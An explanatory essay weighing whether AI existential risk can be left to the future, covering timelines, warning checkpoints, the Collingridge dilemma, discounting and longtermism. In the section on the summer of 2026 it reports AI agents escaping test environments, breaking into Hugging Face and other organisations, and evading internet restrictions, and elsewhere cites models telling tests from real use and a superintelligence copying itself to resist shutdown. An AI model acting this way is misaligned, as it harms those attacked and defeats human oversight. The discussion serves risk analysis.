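He expected the truth to lie between the two models and trusted neither very far. Each estimate came from only five to eight people, who disagreed widely. In the first calculation, combining their most extreme answers gives results from about 0.1 to about 150. He concluded that the two kinds of work were probably of similar value and that people might be neglecting the early scenarios. He thought embarrassment might be one cause, because someone who spends 20 years preparing for an early arrival that never comes will seem to have wasted the time, even if the decision was sensible.

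Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean by 2035, and wrote that almost everyone thought a later date much more likely. The Metaculus median is now earlier than 2035. Current forecasts may be too early, but a planner who relied on the 2015 consensus would now have much less time than expected.

Slow projects can be worthwhile even if transformative AI might arrive early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while specialists in AI safety may be neglecting work that would be useful only if AI comes late.

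### Whether there will be enough warning

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to wait for clearer evidence that the danger is near. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the Noema essay that proposes checkpoints, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming more credible. They point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy its own supply chain unless machines could already run everything from mining to chip-making. Automating all of that would take a long time, partly because robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step. A government building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another visible warning.

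Richards and colleagues would let some research on the danger continue, but they object to making it a global priority. They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, on which society spends little because a strike is improbable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an asteroid to make the opposite point. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that if astronomers found a large one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to worry or wait until 2068 to begin work, because we can't tell in advance how long a solution will take.

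The two examples differ mainly in probability. Russell's asteroid will hit unless someone deflects it, while Richards and colleagues have in mind one that nobody has found. Russell's example answers people who dismiss a danger only because it is distant, but it gives no reason to think a catastrophe from AI is likely. Waiting is also more reasonable for asteroids than for AI, because astronomers search for asteroids and can calculate the orbits of known ones decades ahead. Even so, NASA tested a defence without waiting for a threat. In 2022 it changed the orbit of a small asteroid that posed no danger by crashing a spacecraft into it.

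Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the checkpoints into those before and those after the arrival of a superintelligence. They think the later ones would probably fail, because such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a system that outperforms people at everything can by assumption defeat whatever they try. It applies less to weaker systems, which may fail visibly and give people a chance to learn.

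Using the earlier checkpoints would require people to recognise a dangerous system and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues consider these checkpoints more promising, but doubt that people can rely on either step. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but wrong answers. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, none of them did.

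Nuclear physics gives an example of each difficulty. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, by Russell's account, within about a day had thought of a neutron chain reaction. A policy of waiting until the leading expert took the possibility seriously would have failed from the start. In early 1939, when Szilard saw that a bomb might be possible, he asked other physicists to keep their results secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published theirs.

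However, the idea took nearly 12 years to become a bomb, and the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938 alerted physicists in many countries more than six years before the first test. People also remember the forecasts that went badly wrong and forget the inventions that never came. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear. A commenter in a 2017 MetaFilter thread of the same title replied that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive.

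Yudkowsky's main argument is about how people respond to evidence they already have. He describes a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent for AI, because no event will make everyone agree that it is time to act.

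Events since then mostly support him on this. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close. AI has since managed them all without producing agreement that it is. The explainer also gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI reached that standard in 2025, and researchers went on disagreeing. The sceptics may have been right not to be persuaded, since a system can excel at one task and be poor at most others. But people who plan to wait still have to say what would change their minds.

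Yudkowsky also wants a timetable from anyone who says it is too early to prepare. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which aliens announce that they will land in thirty years. People who want to wait would need a list of what to do and how long before the landing to start each part. Without one, he says, they are procrastinating. Richards and colleagues name several checkpoints but do not estimate how much time would remain after each. A checkpoint gives enough warning only if the time between it and the harm covers the lead time plus a safety margin. A fully automated economy might meet that condition if it takes decades to build. A test showing that a new model can hide its plans might come only months before someone uses the model.

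The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the difficulty of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may commit themselves to measures that do not work, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. Better testing would ease the dilemma, but the report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result may not show how a model will behave after release.

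### What happened after the warnings of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested the checkpoints argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their supposedly isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The companies strengthened their controls and paused some training for several weeks.

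These events support the view of Richards and colleagues. The systems failed visibly and did limited damage, long before they could do without human beings, and their developers responded. The pauses are also evidence against the pessimism of Swoboda and colleagues, who took the failure of the 2023 letter as evidence that laboratories would not stop when the stakes were higher. Two leading companies stopped some of their work without waiting for all their competitors to do the same.

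But the companies did not know in advance. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, and Anthropic disclosed its earliest case about three months after it happened. The pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run at the end of August, then paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

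If a company has found and fixed the fault, it should resume work under a working system of checkpoints, so resuming does not prove that it ignored the warning. The second OpenAI incident suggests that at least one set of fixes was incomplete, though it does not show that later ones will fail. A pause of a few weeks may be long enough to repair a test environment, but it is too short to found a research field or negotiate a treaty, so it does little for anyone who has put off work with a ten-year lead time.

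A warning also needs someone with the authority and the will to act on it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) recalls that the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold had stiffened its rubber seals. Engineers at the supplier had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. Price adds that the shuttle at least had institutions responsible for weighing such advice, while AI had none in 2023. In 2026, each AI company still decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

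### A danger that people are making

People are building the AI that might harm them, whereas the discussion so far has treated the danger as something that arrives from outside, like an asteroid. Russell used this point against Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars. In *Human Compatible* he suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

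The premise of Independence holds only if nothing people do now makes the danger worse or closes off a remedy. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why new technologies rarely meet this condition. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

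Lead in petrol, which Collingridge discusses, fits the pattern closely. In 1924 workers who made the additive went mad and died, and public health experts warned about the exhaust fumes. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Carmakers then designed engines around the fuel. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

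Ord's nearsightedness argument and the Collingridge dilemma both start from how little people know early on, but they lead to different advice. Ord's argument supports delaying specific safety research until people know more. Collingridge wanted people to keep their decisions easy to reverse, so that they could correct any mistakes they discovered. People can do both by postponing detailed solutions and avoiding commitments that would rule those solutions out later.

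Economists had already shown why keeping options open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached the result separately in 1974. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 and would destroy a valley for ever. The valley will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances, so on average it is worth 9 and the dam looks better. But suppose people will learn the valley's true value in ten years and can still build the dam then. Half the time they will keep a valley worth 18, and half the time they will build a dam worth 10:

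0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 14

Waiting is worth 14 and building now is worth 10. The difference of 4 is the option value, and waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 4. Waiting has this extra value because building the dam destroys the valley permanently, while waiting leaves both choices open. This holds even if no one dislikes risk.

For AI, the clearest equivalent of the dam is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company that keeps them private can still publish them next year, but once thousands of people have downloaded them, nobody can recall them. Uncertainty about the danger is therefore a reason to delay publishing, though people who want to leave AI risk to the future usually treat uncertainty as a reason to delay precautions.

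Option value does not always favour caution. The economist Robert Pindyck has pointed out that precautions in environmental policy can be irreversible too, because nobody can recover the money spent on them. A badly designed law may also be hard to repeal, and delaying AI delays its benefits, including medical advances that might have saved lives. But these arguments apply more to some precautions than to others. Research that turns out to be unnecessary wastes a limited sum, whereas skipping it could mean permanently losing a chance to prevent an existential catastrophe.

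Reversible choices can become hard to undo if enough other choices depend on them. This is path dependence, and Price quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning that present decisions about technology may heavily constrain future ones. The extreme case is lock-in, where later people cannot reverse a choice without unreasonable expense or disruption. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might work its way into power grids and banks so deeply that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. People could create the same problem without any scheming by the AI. If hospitals, banks and armies dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it, later governments might be unable to turn it off without severely disrupting those institutions.

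It is uncertain how far this has already happened, and people sometimes get out of such situations. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators and spray cans worldwide relied on them. Manufacturers had found substitutes, which made the change much easier. A company can still delete an AI model that it has never released, and a government can replace a weak law. But Independence is a strong claim, and releasing a single dangerous model that can't be withdrawn would make it false.

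Even without lock-in, independence fails because the arrival of advanced AI, unlike the brightening of the sun, depends partly on how much companies spend and how quickly they choose to go. When they speed up, they leave less time for preparation, so a developer who says that later people will have plenty of time may be reducing that time.

Someone who doubts that advanced AI will arrive soon can accept all of this. Even if it is eighty years away, the people who face it will have to deal with the released models, laws and dependence on AI that earlier generations leave them. They may know far more than people do today, and they should make many of the decisions. But people alive today are helping to create this danger, whereas they play no part in the brightening of the sun, which can be left to people a billion years from now. Leaving the danger entirely to future people would mean leaving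 them the decision to build advanced AI as well, and those who want its benefits today do not propose that.

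## Whether later harm counts for less

Someone can accept that advanced AI may arrive within decades, and that people are helping to create the danger, and still think that harm to later people matters less than benefits today. This is the premise of Lesser weight. Economists and governments routinely reduce the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage a year, called the social discount rate, which seems to support the premise. But most of that percentage usually reflects something other than a judgement that later people matter less. Even a high rate leaves a harm ten years away with at least half its weight.

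### What a yearly rate does to a distant harm

Discounting is compound interest in reverse. At 3% a year, for example, a harm n years from now counts for 1/1.03ⁿ as much as the same harm today.

| Yearly rate | Weight left after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1.4% | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 3% | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| 7% | 51% | 13% | 0.1% |

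Over a billion years, any of these rates reduces the weight of losing the oceans to practically nothing. Even at 0.1%, the weight starts with more than 430,000 zeros after the decimal point. Higher rates have a large effect within a few centuries. At 3%, 3,000 deaths from the asteroid due in 2300 would count for less than one death now.

A discount rate high enough to make the sun's eventual death negligible only slightly reduces the weight of a danger ten years away. If a catastrophe came in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median year for AGI, it would keep 49% of its weight at an annual rate of 3% and 20% at 7%. These reductions are small compared with the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 10%, is a million times Ng's illustrative figure of 1 in 10 million, although the two estimates cover different periods and slightly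 different outcomes. Anyone who dismisses the danger from AI therefore has to argue mainly that it is improbable.

The same discount rate applies to benefits. A cure expected in 2050 loses as much weight as a catastrophe expected in 2050, so nobody can consistently discount the catastrophe and count the cure in full.

### Where the rate comes from

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. The philosopher Greaves explains the reasoning in *Discounting for climate change*. Suppose a society can give up a little consumption today for some extra consumption in t years. "Consumption" here means anything economists can put a price on, including clean air and safety as well as food and books. The value of the later gain depends on two things.

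One is whether society gives well-being less weight just because it comes later. If that weight falls at a rate of δ (delta) a year, then after t years it has shrunk to:

e^(−δt)

The other is how rich the later people are, since an extra pound does less good to a rich person than to a poor one. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption per person. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when consumption rises by 1%. After t years of growth, the value of an extra pound has shrunk to:

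e^(−ηgt)

Multiplying the two gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the value of extra consumption falls each year by:

r = δ + ηg

Under the Ramsey rule, the social discount rate is pure time preference plus a growth term. The growth term is the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer, multiplied by how fast they are getting richer.

The least familiar term, η, measures how much less good an extra pound does for someone with a higher income. If η is 1, a person with twice the income gets half as much good from the pound, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. Greaves describes a thought experiment for choosing a value, in which money is carried in a leaky bucket from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000. Anyone who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until 60% of the money leaks away is committed to an η of 1, while a limit of 80% implies an η of about 1.75.

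The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his review for the British government, and William Nordhaus, a leading climate economist, chose the following:

Stern: 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%

Nordhaus: 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%

A harm 100 years away keeps about 25% of its weight at Stern's discount rate and less than 1% at Nordhaus's. Stern recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended a gradual start, and Greaves attributes this disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates. Pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later, accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from their different views about economic growth and how much extra money is worth to richer people.

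### Four reasons to discount

The Ramsey rule and its extensions combine four reasons for discounting: impatience, the expectation that later people will be richer, the chance that no one will be alive by then, and uncertainty. Only impatience, in the form of pure time preference, is a case of Lesser weight.

Discounting for wealth would apply equally between a rich person and a poor person alive today, so it does not imply that later people matter less. It also applies to pounds rather than lives, and a person who dies in a richer century does not lose less by dying. It also assumes that growth continues, which a catastrophe would prevent. If consumption shrank by 1% a year and η were 2, the second term of the rule would be −2%, and an extra pound would be worth more later than now.

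The Ramsey rule is also limited because it holds only for small changes to society's current path. Greaves notes that this makes it a poor guide to how much the whole world should do about climate change, and a catastrophe from AI would be a larger change still. To compare a future with a catastrophe to one without, an economist has to add up the well-being in each, which still requires a value for δ.

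Stern thought pure time preference indefensible. He set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that something other than climate change would wipe out humanity first. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century. According to Jim Holt's 2021 review in The New York Review of Books, Ord's *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. That is about 0.18% a year, which would still leave a harm 100 years away with 83% of its weight. Ord attributed most of the risk to AI, and it would make no sense to count that part as a reason for neglecting the danger from AI.

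Uncertainty about an action's effects is a reason to multiply each effect by its probability, but it does not justify discounting later effects by a fixed percentage a year, because uncertainty does not grow steadily with time. Astronomers, for example, know more about how bright the sun will be in a billion years than anyone knows about AI in 2030.

Uncertainty about the discount rate lowers the rate for distant effects. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that planners should average the weights that the possible rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A harm 100 years away then keeps either 37% or 0.1% of its weight. The average is about 18.5%, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%. Over 10 years, the equivalent rate is 3.5%. Christian Gollier, another economist, showed that a similar-looking method gives the opposite result,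 with rates that rise over time. Greaves reports that most participants in the debate that followed now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers the discount rate, because a cautious planner will set more aside for later people if they might turn out poor. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, cite Gollier's estimate that the reduction is about one percentage point.

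### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. Ramsey agreed, calling discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see why the year should alter the value of the cure. John Rawls also saw no grounds for discounting for time alone. Critics sometimes associate Sidgwick's view with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but Rawls was one of that theory's most prominent opponents.

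The economist Tyler Cowen argued against pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and the difference would affect nobody else. The later life seems the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. But a planner with a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) may rank it lower.

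Pure time preference also raises a problem about how to weigh the past. If δ applies to the past as well as the future, then at 1% a year a death in 1726 was about 20 times as bad as a death in 2026, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. Greaves imagines Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but gives tomorrow's enjoyment 60% less weight than today's. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because one at 40% of its weight beats two at 16%. By Wednesday he gives both days equal weight and wishes he had waited, as he could have predicted on Monday.

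Greaves considers this a mild form of inconsistency, because Ben never tries to reverse his plan while he still can. It is more serious when lives are at stake. A government that today discounts deaths in 2046 can predict that the government of 2046 will give them full weight.

### The case for it

Many economists still defend a positive rate of pure time preference (δ). Kenneth Arrow thought that morality does not demand complete impartiality, and that a generation may favour itself just as people may favour their friends and families over strangers. He calculated that without pure time preference, under assumptions that looked plausible, people would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway.

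Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that later well-being can be just as valuable as present well-being even if no one has a duty to produce as much of it as possible. On this view, Arrow found a limit on what people owe, but that limit doesn't make a later death less bad. Other economists reject Arrow's assumptions. With a higher η, extra consumption is worth less to the richer people of the future, so the present generation has to save less for them.

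Arrow's objection is also weaker when the sacrifice is modest. Holt reported in 2021 that the world was spending less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on preventing technology from destroying humanity. That spending could grow a thousandfold and still be under 1% of income. The objection would be stronger against a proposal to give up AI altogether, which might require a very large sacrifice.

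The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 2017 that a zero rate has absurd or extremely radical implications if taken literally, and that the usual arguments against time preference are weaker than most philosophers think. If the future is endless, undiscounted well-being can add up to infinity, which makes many options impossible to rank. But the economist Partha Dasgupta has pointed out that any positive rate, however tiny, solves this problem, so the problem is not a reason to choose 1% or 2%.

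A different defence appeals to democracy. Nordhaus and Weitzman objected that Stern was overriding the preferences people reveal when they save and invest. However, a person who prefers a holiday this year to a better one next year is choosing for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that such a preference may deserve some respect within a life, but that between generations the gains and losses fall on different people. Whether a government should adopt its voters' impatience towards later people depends on its role. The economist Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only its present citizens' preferences, while Arthur Pigou called it a trustee for the unborn as well.

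Perhaps the best argument for pure time preference comes from special obligations, the stronger duties people have to those close to them. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, Mogensen starts from the view, held by most people, that parents may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about remote descendants. Since the next generation consists of our children, and later generations are increasingly distant relatives, a positive rate of pure time preference (δ) could represent the weakening of kinship.

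Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. The first was that special ties make no difference to whether someone may inflict a grave harm. Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto one person. Diverting it seems much harder to justify if that person is your own child. The second objection was that people should never count their descendants for less than living strangers, so δ has to fall towards zero with time. Mogensen accepts this and sees nothing irrational in a falling rate, because each generation consists of different people with different relatives.

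The second objection still strictly limits how much kinship can justify discounting. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one life now outweighs 1,710 lives in 500 years. Someone who discounts their descendants that heavily because of kinship would also have to value one relative above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive.

Kinship also gives an individual no reason to discount other people's descendants, but Mogensen suggests that it can still guide humanity as a whole. He imagines two mothers who each have a child drowning beside a stranger. They can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, humanity as a group might have reason to favour the next generation over later ones. But if advanced AI arrives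 when most forecasters expect and causes a catastrophe then, the victims will be people now alive, their children and their grandchildren, the people humanity would have most reason to favour under this argument.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time strengthens the duty to save people even without kinship. He imagines a woman in a sealed bunker who can disarm one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of those he asked thought she should disarm the first. This evidence is informal and supports only a weak preference. Treating 6,000 deaths in seventy years as equal to 5,000 now implies a discount rate of about 0.26% a year. At that rate, a harm ten years away keeps 97% of its weight.

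Lloyd also discusses a survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick, in which the answers depended on how he asked the question. Of the respondents, 64% said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd suggests that it is consistent to regard two deaths as equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Even so, he thinks the weight given to later people should never fall to zero.

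### The rates that experts and governments use

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists and other scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked which rate an international organisation should use for public projects with effects more than a century away. The median recommendation among the 185 who gave figures was 2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. Respondents agreed more about which rates were acceptable, as 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and over three-quarters could accept 2%.

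The respondents disagreed more about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a few much higher answers raised the mean to 1.1%. At the median rate, a harm keeps 95% of its weight after ten years and 61% after a century. Only 30% of those invited supplied figures, although Drupp and colleagues found no systematic bias in the recommended rates. Some experts therefore support giving later harm less weight, but the median rate would justify only a small reduction for dangers expected within the lifetimes of people now alive.

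Governments use higher rates, at least for the next few decades. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance applied the Ramsey rule:

1.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5%

It lowered the rate in steps for more distant effects, eventually to 1%. French guidance from 2005 used 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that.

The United States has changed its discount rates twice since 2023. Circular A-4, the guide for assessing regulations that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies, had used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption since 2003. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB calculated the new rate by almost the same method that had produced the 3% in 2003, but with newer data.

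EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump ordered OMB in early 2025 to revoke the new version and restore the old one. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the economist Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, confirms the return to the 2003 version. The discount rates that OMB (2026) issued in March belong to a different circular and do not apply to regulations. Restoring the old version makes a large difference to long-term rules. Preventing a billion dollars of harm in 30 years is worth $552 million today at a discount rate of 2%, $412 million at 3% and $131 million at 7%.

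These American rates are based on market returns, not on a judgment about how much later people matter. The reasoning is that money spent on a project could be invested instead, and later people would be better off with the investment if it earned more than the project. This is a good argument when money can make up for the harm, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to receive the money.

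### People who may never exist

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the classic example, which Holt retells, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people would probably see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

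Holt objects that this reasoning would require people today to sacrifice too much. Suppose each century of civilisation has the same value, V, and humanity has a one in six chance of destroying itself in each century. It would then last six centuries on average, so its future is worth 6V. Halving the risk permanently would double that to 12V. If only natural dangers remained, at 1 in 10,000 a century, the future would be worth 10,000V, and almost any sacrifice now would seem worthwhile.

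These enormous gains depend on lowering the risk for every later century as well. If people today halve the risk for this century alone, the expected future becomes:

V + 11/12 × 6V = 6.5V

The gain is then half a century's worth of value, rather than six centuries' worth. That still justifies a large effort, but not an unlimited one. Ord rejects "strong longtermism", the version that says effects on the far future matter most when choosing what to do.

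Person-affecting views provide another way to resist Parfit's conclusion. The simplest holds that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never come into existence lose nothing, so the second war is worse than the first only because it also kills the last 1%. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. On this view, most people are right that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

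Someone who excludes people who might never exist can reject longtermism completely without accepting Lesser weight, because this view does not discount harm to people who will exist whatever we do. If AI killed everyone in 2040, the victims would include most of the people now alive, and their deaths would count in full.

The non-identity problem makes it harder to say that a policy harms later generations. Suppose a country burns its fuel quickly and leaves its people poorer in 2300. The policy also changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries the population consists of entirely different people than it would have otherwise. The people of 2300 are poor, but their lives are worth living, and none of them would have been born if the country had burned its fuel more slowly, so it is hard to name anyone whom the policy made worse off.

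The philosopher Duncan Purves has defended some discounting on the grounds that the further off people are, the more likely it is that they owe their existence to our choices. Few philosophers conclude that a policy is harmless because the people it harms would not otherwise have been born. Mogensen calls it absurd to think that the well-being of later people does not matter merely because our choices affect who they are. The argument also has little force over short periods. Everyone who will be over ten in 2036 is already alive, so nobody can use it to excuse a harm to them.

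### Whether anyone can predict the far future

Even if later people matter equally, we may have no idea how to help them. *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* (Tristan D, 2024) summarises a 2024 paper in which the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Karolina Kudlek make this objection. They argue that nobody can estimate what today's medical research will lead to in 10,000 years, let alone in millions. Values also change unpredictably, so nobody can say what people in the distant future will care about. Contraceptives, for example, helped change attitudes to sexual freedom.

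Ord replied in the discussion below the summary that similar arguments would count against helping people in distant countries. Another commenter pointed out that we can visit a distant country and see what its people need. Ord answered that we can predict some needs without a visit. Whatever later people value, they will need to exist, and they will be better off if civilisation has not collapsed and they have resources to use as they choose.

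This is a good answer for extinction, whose main long-term effect is unusually easy to predict because no later generation can reverse it. It is weaker as an argument that preventing extinction does good over millions of years, because the future might contain mostly suffering, as Tristan D noted. It is weaker still for actions whose effects later events could cancel, such as passing a law. The long-term benefits of AI are uncertain too, so anyone who rejects forecasts of harm to people in 10,000 years should also reject promises of their prosperity.

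Lundgren and Kudlek also argue that thinking about the far future makes no difference to what we should do. They say people did not need to consider the next million years to see that slavery should end, and the reasons for preventing an existential catastrophe are clear from its effects on the present and the next few generations. They accept these reasons but reject the longtermist one. One commenter replied that the far future can still affect how much to spend on preventing extinction, which may be only one good cause among several if we count the next 200 years, but far more important than the others if we count everything after that.

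## Realised and promised benefits of AI

Researchers have already measured some of AI's benefits in use. But the benefits that would matter most, such as cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, are still promises, and they probably depend on systems that nobody has built. Likewise, AI has already done some harm, but an existential catastrophe would probably require much more capable systems.

The table below classes each example of a benefit or danger as realised if it has already occurred, near if today's systems or modest improvements on them could cause it, and speculative if it depends on far more capable systems.

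| | Realised | Near | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Developers release more software | New drugs from research that uses today's protein-prediction tools | A century of medical progress within ten years |
| Dangers | AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers | Many junior office workers lose their jobs | AI permanently takes control from people |

Contrasting the present benefits of AI with its distant dangers means comparing realised gains, such as extra software, with speculative harms, such as the permanent loss of human control. It is fairer to compare realised benefits with realised harms, which are both fairly modest, and speculative benefits with speculative harms, which are both enormous and uncertain.

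### Benefits that researchers have measured

Software is the easiest place to look for benefits, because developers adopted AI early and leave public records of their work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes) that credit an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. But a commit can range from a corrected comma to a finished feature, so the count does not show how much usable software people gained.

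Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the code through to the finished product. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They estimate that developers who use every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produce much more code but only somewhat more software:

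- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits
- 1.5 times as many active projects
- 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that other people can use

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human work. Suppose code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and have equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

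output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Different weights would change these figures, but output would still have an upper limit.

A program benefits people only if someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. Yet total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could have large benefits.

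Other studies of coding give mixed results. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds that coding agents raised monthly commits by 36% in projects that had not used AI before. Where developers already had AI in their editing software, the rise was 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%, which may make it harder to maintain. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, though the trial used tools from early 2025.

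The effect on company earnings is smaller still. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, fewer than two in five respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit at all, and most of those attributed less than 5% of the profit to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on the wider economy mixed, because any effect is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Earnings can also exclude benefits to customers, such as free advice from a chatbot.

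Some of the best evidence of AI's benefits comes from medicine, and much of it concerns specialised systems. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 29% more cancers than those who followed the usual procedure, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The trial did not show that fewer women died, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Even so, a health service can use such a system without waiting for advanced AI.

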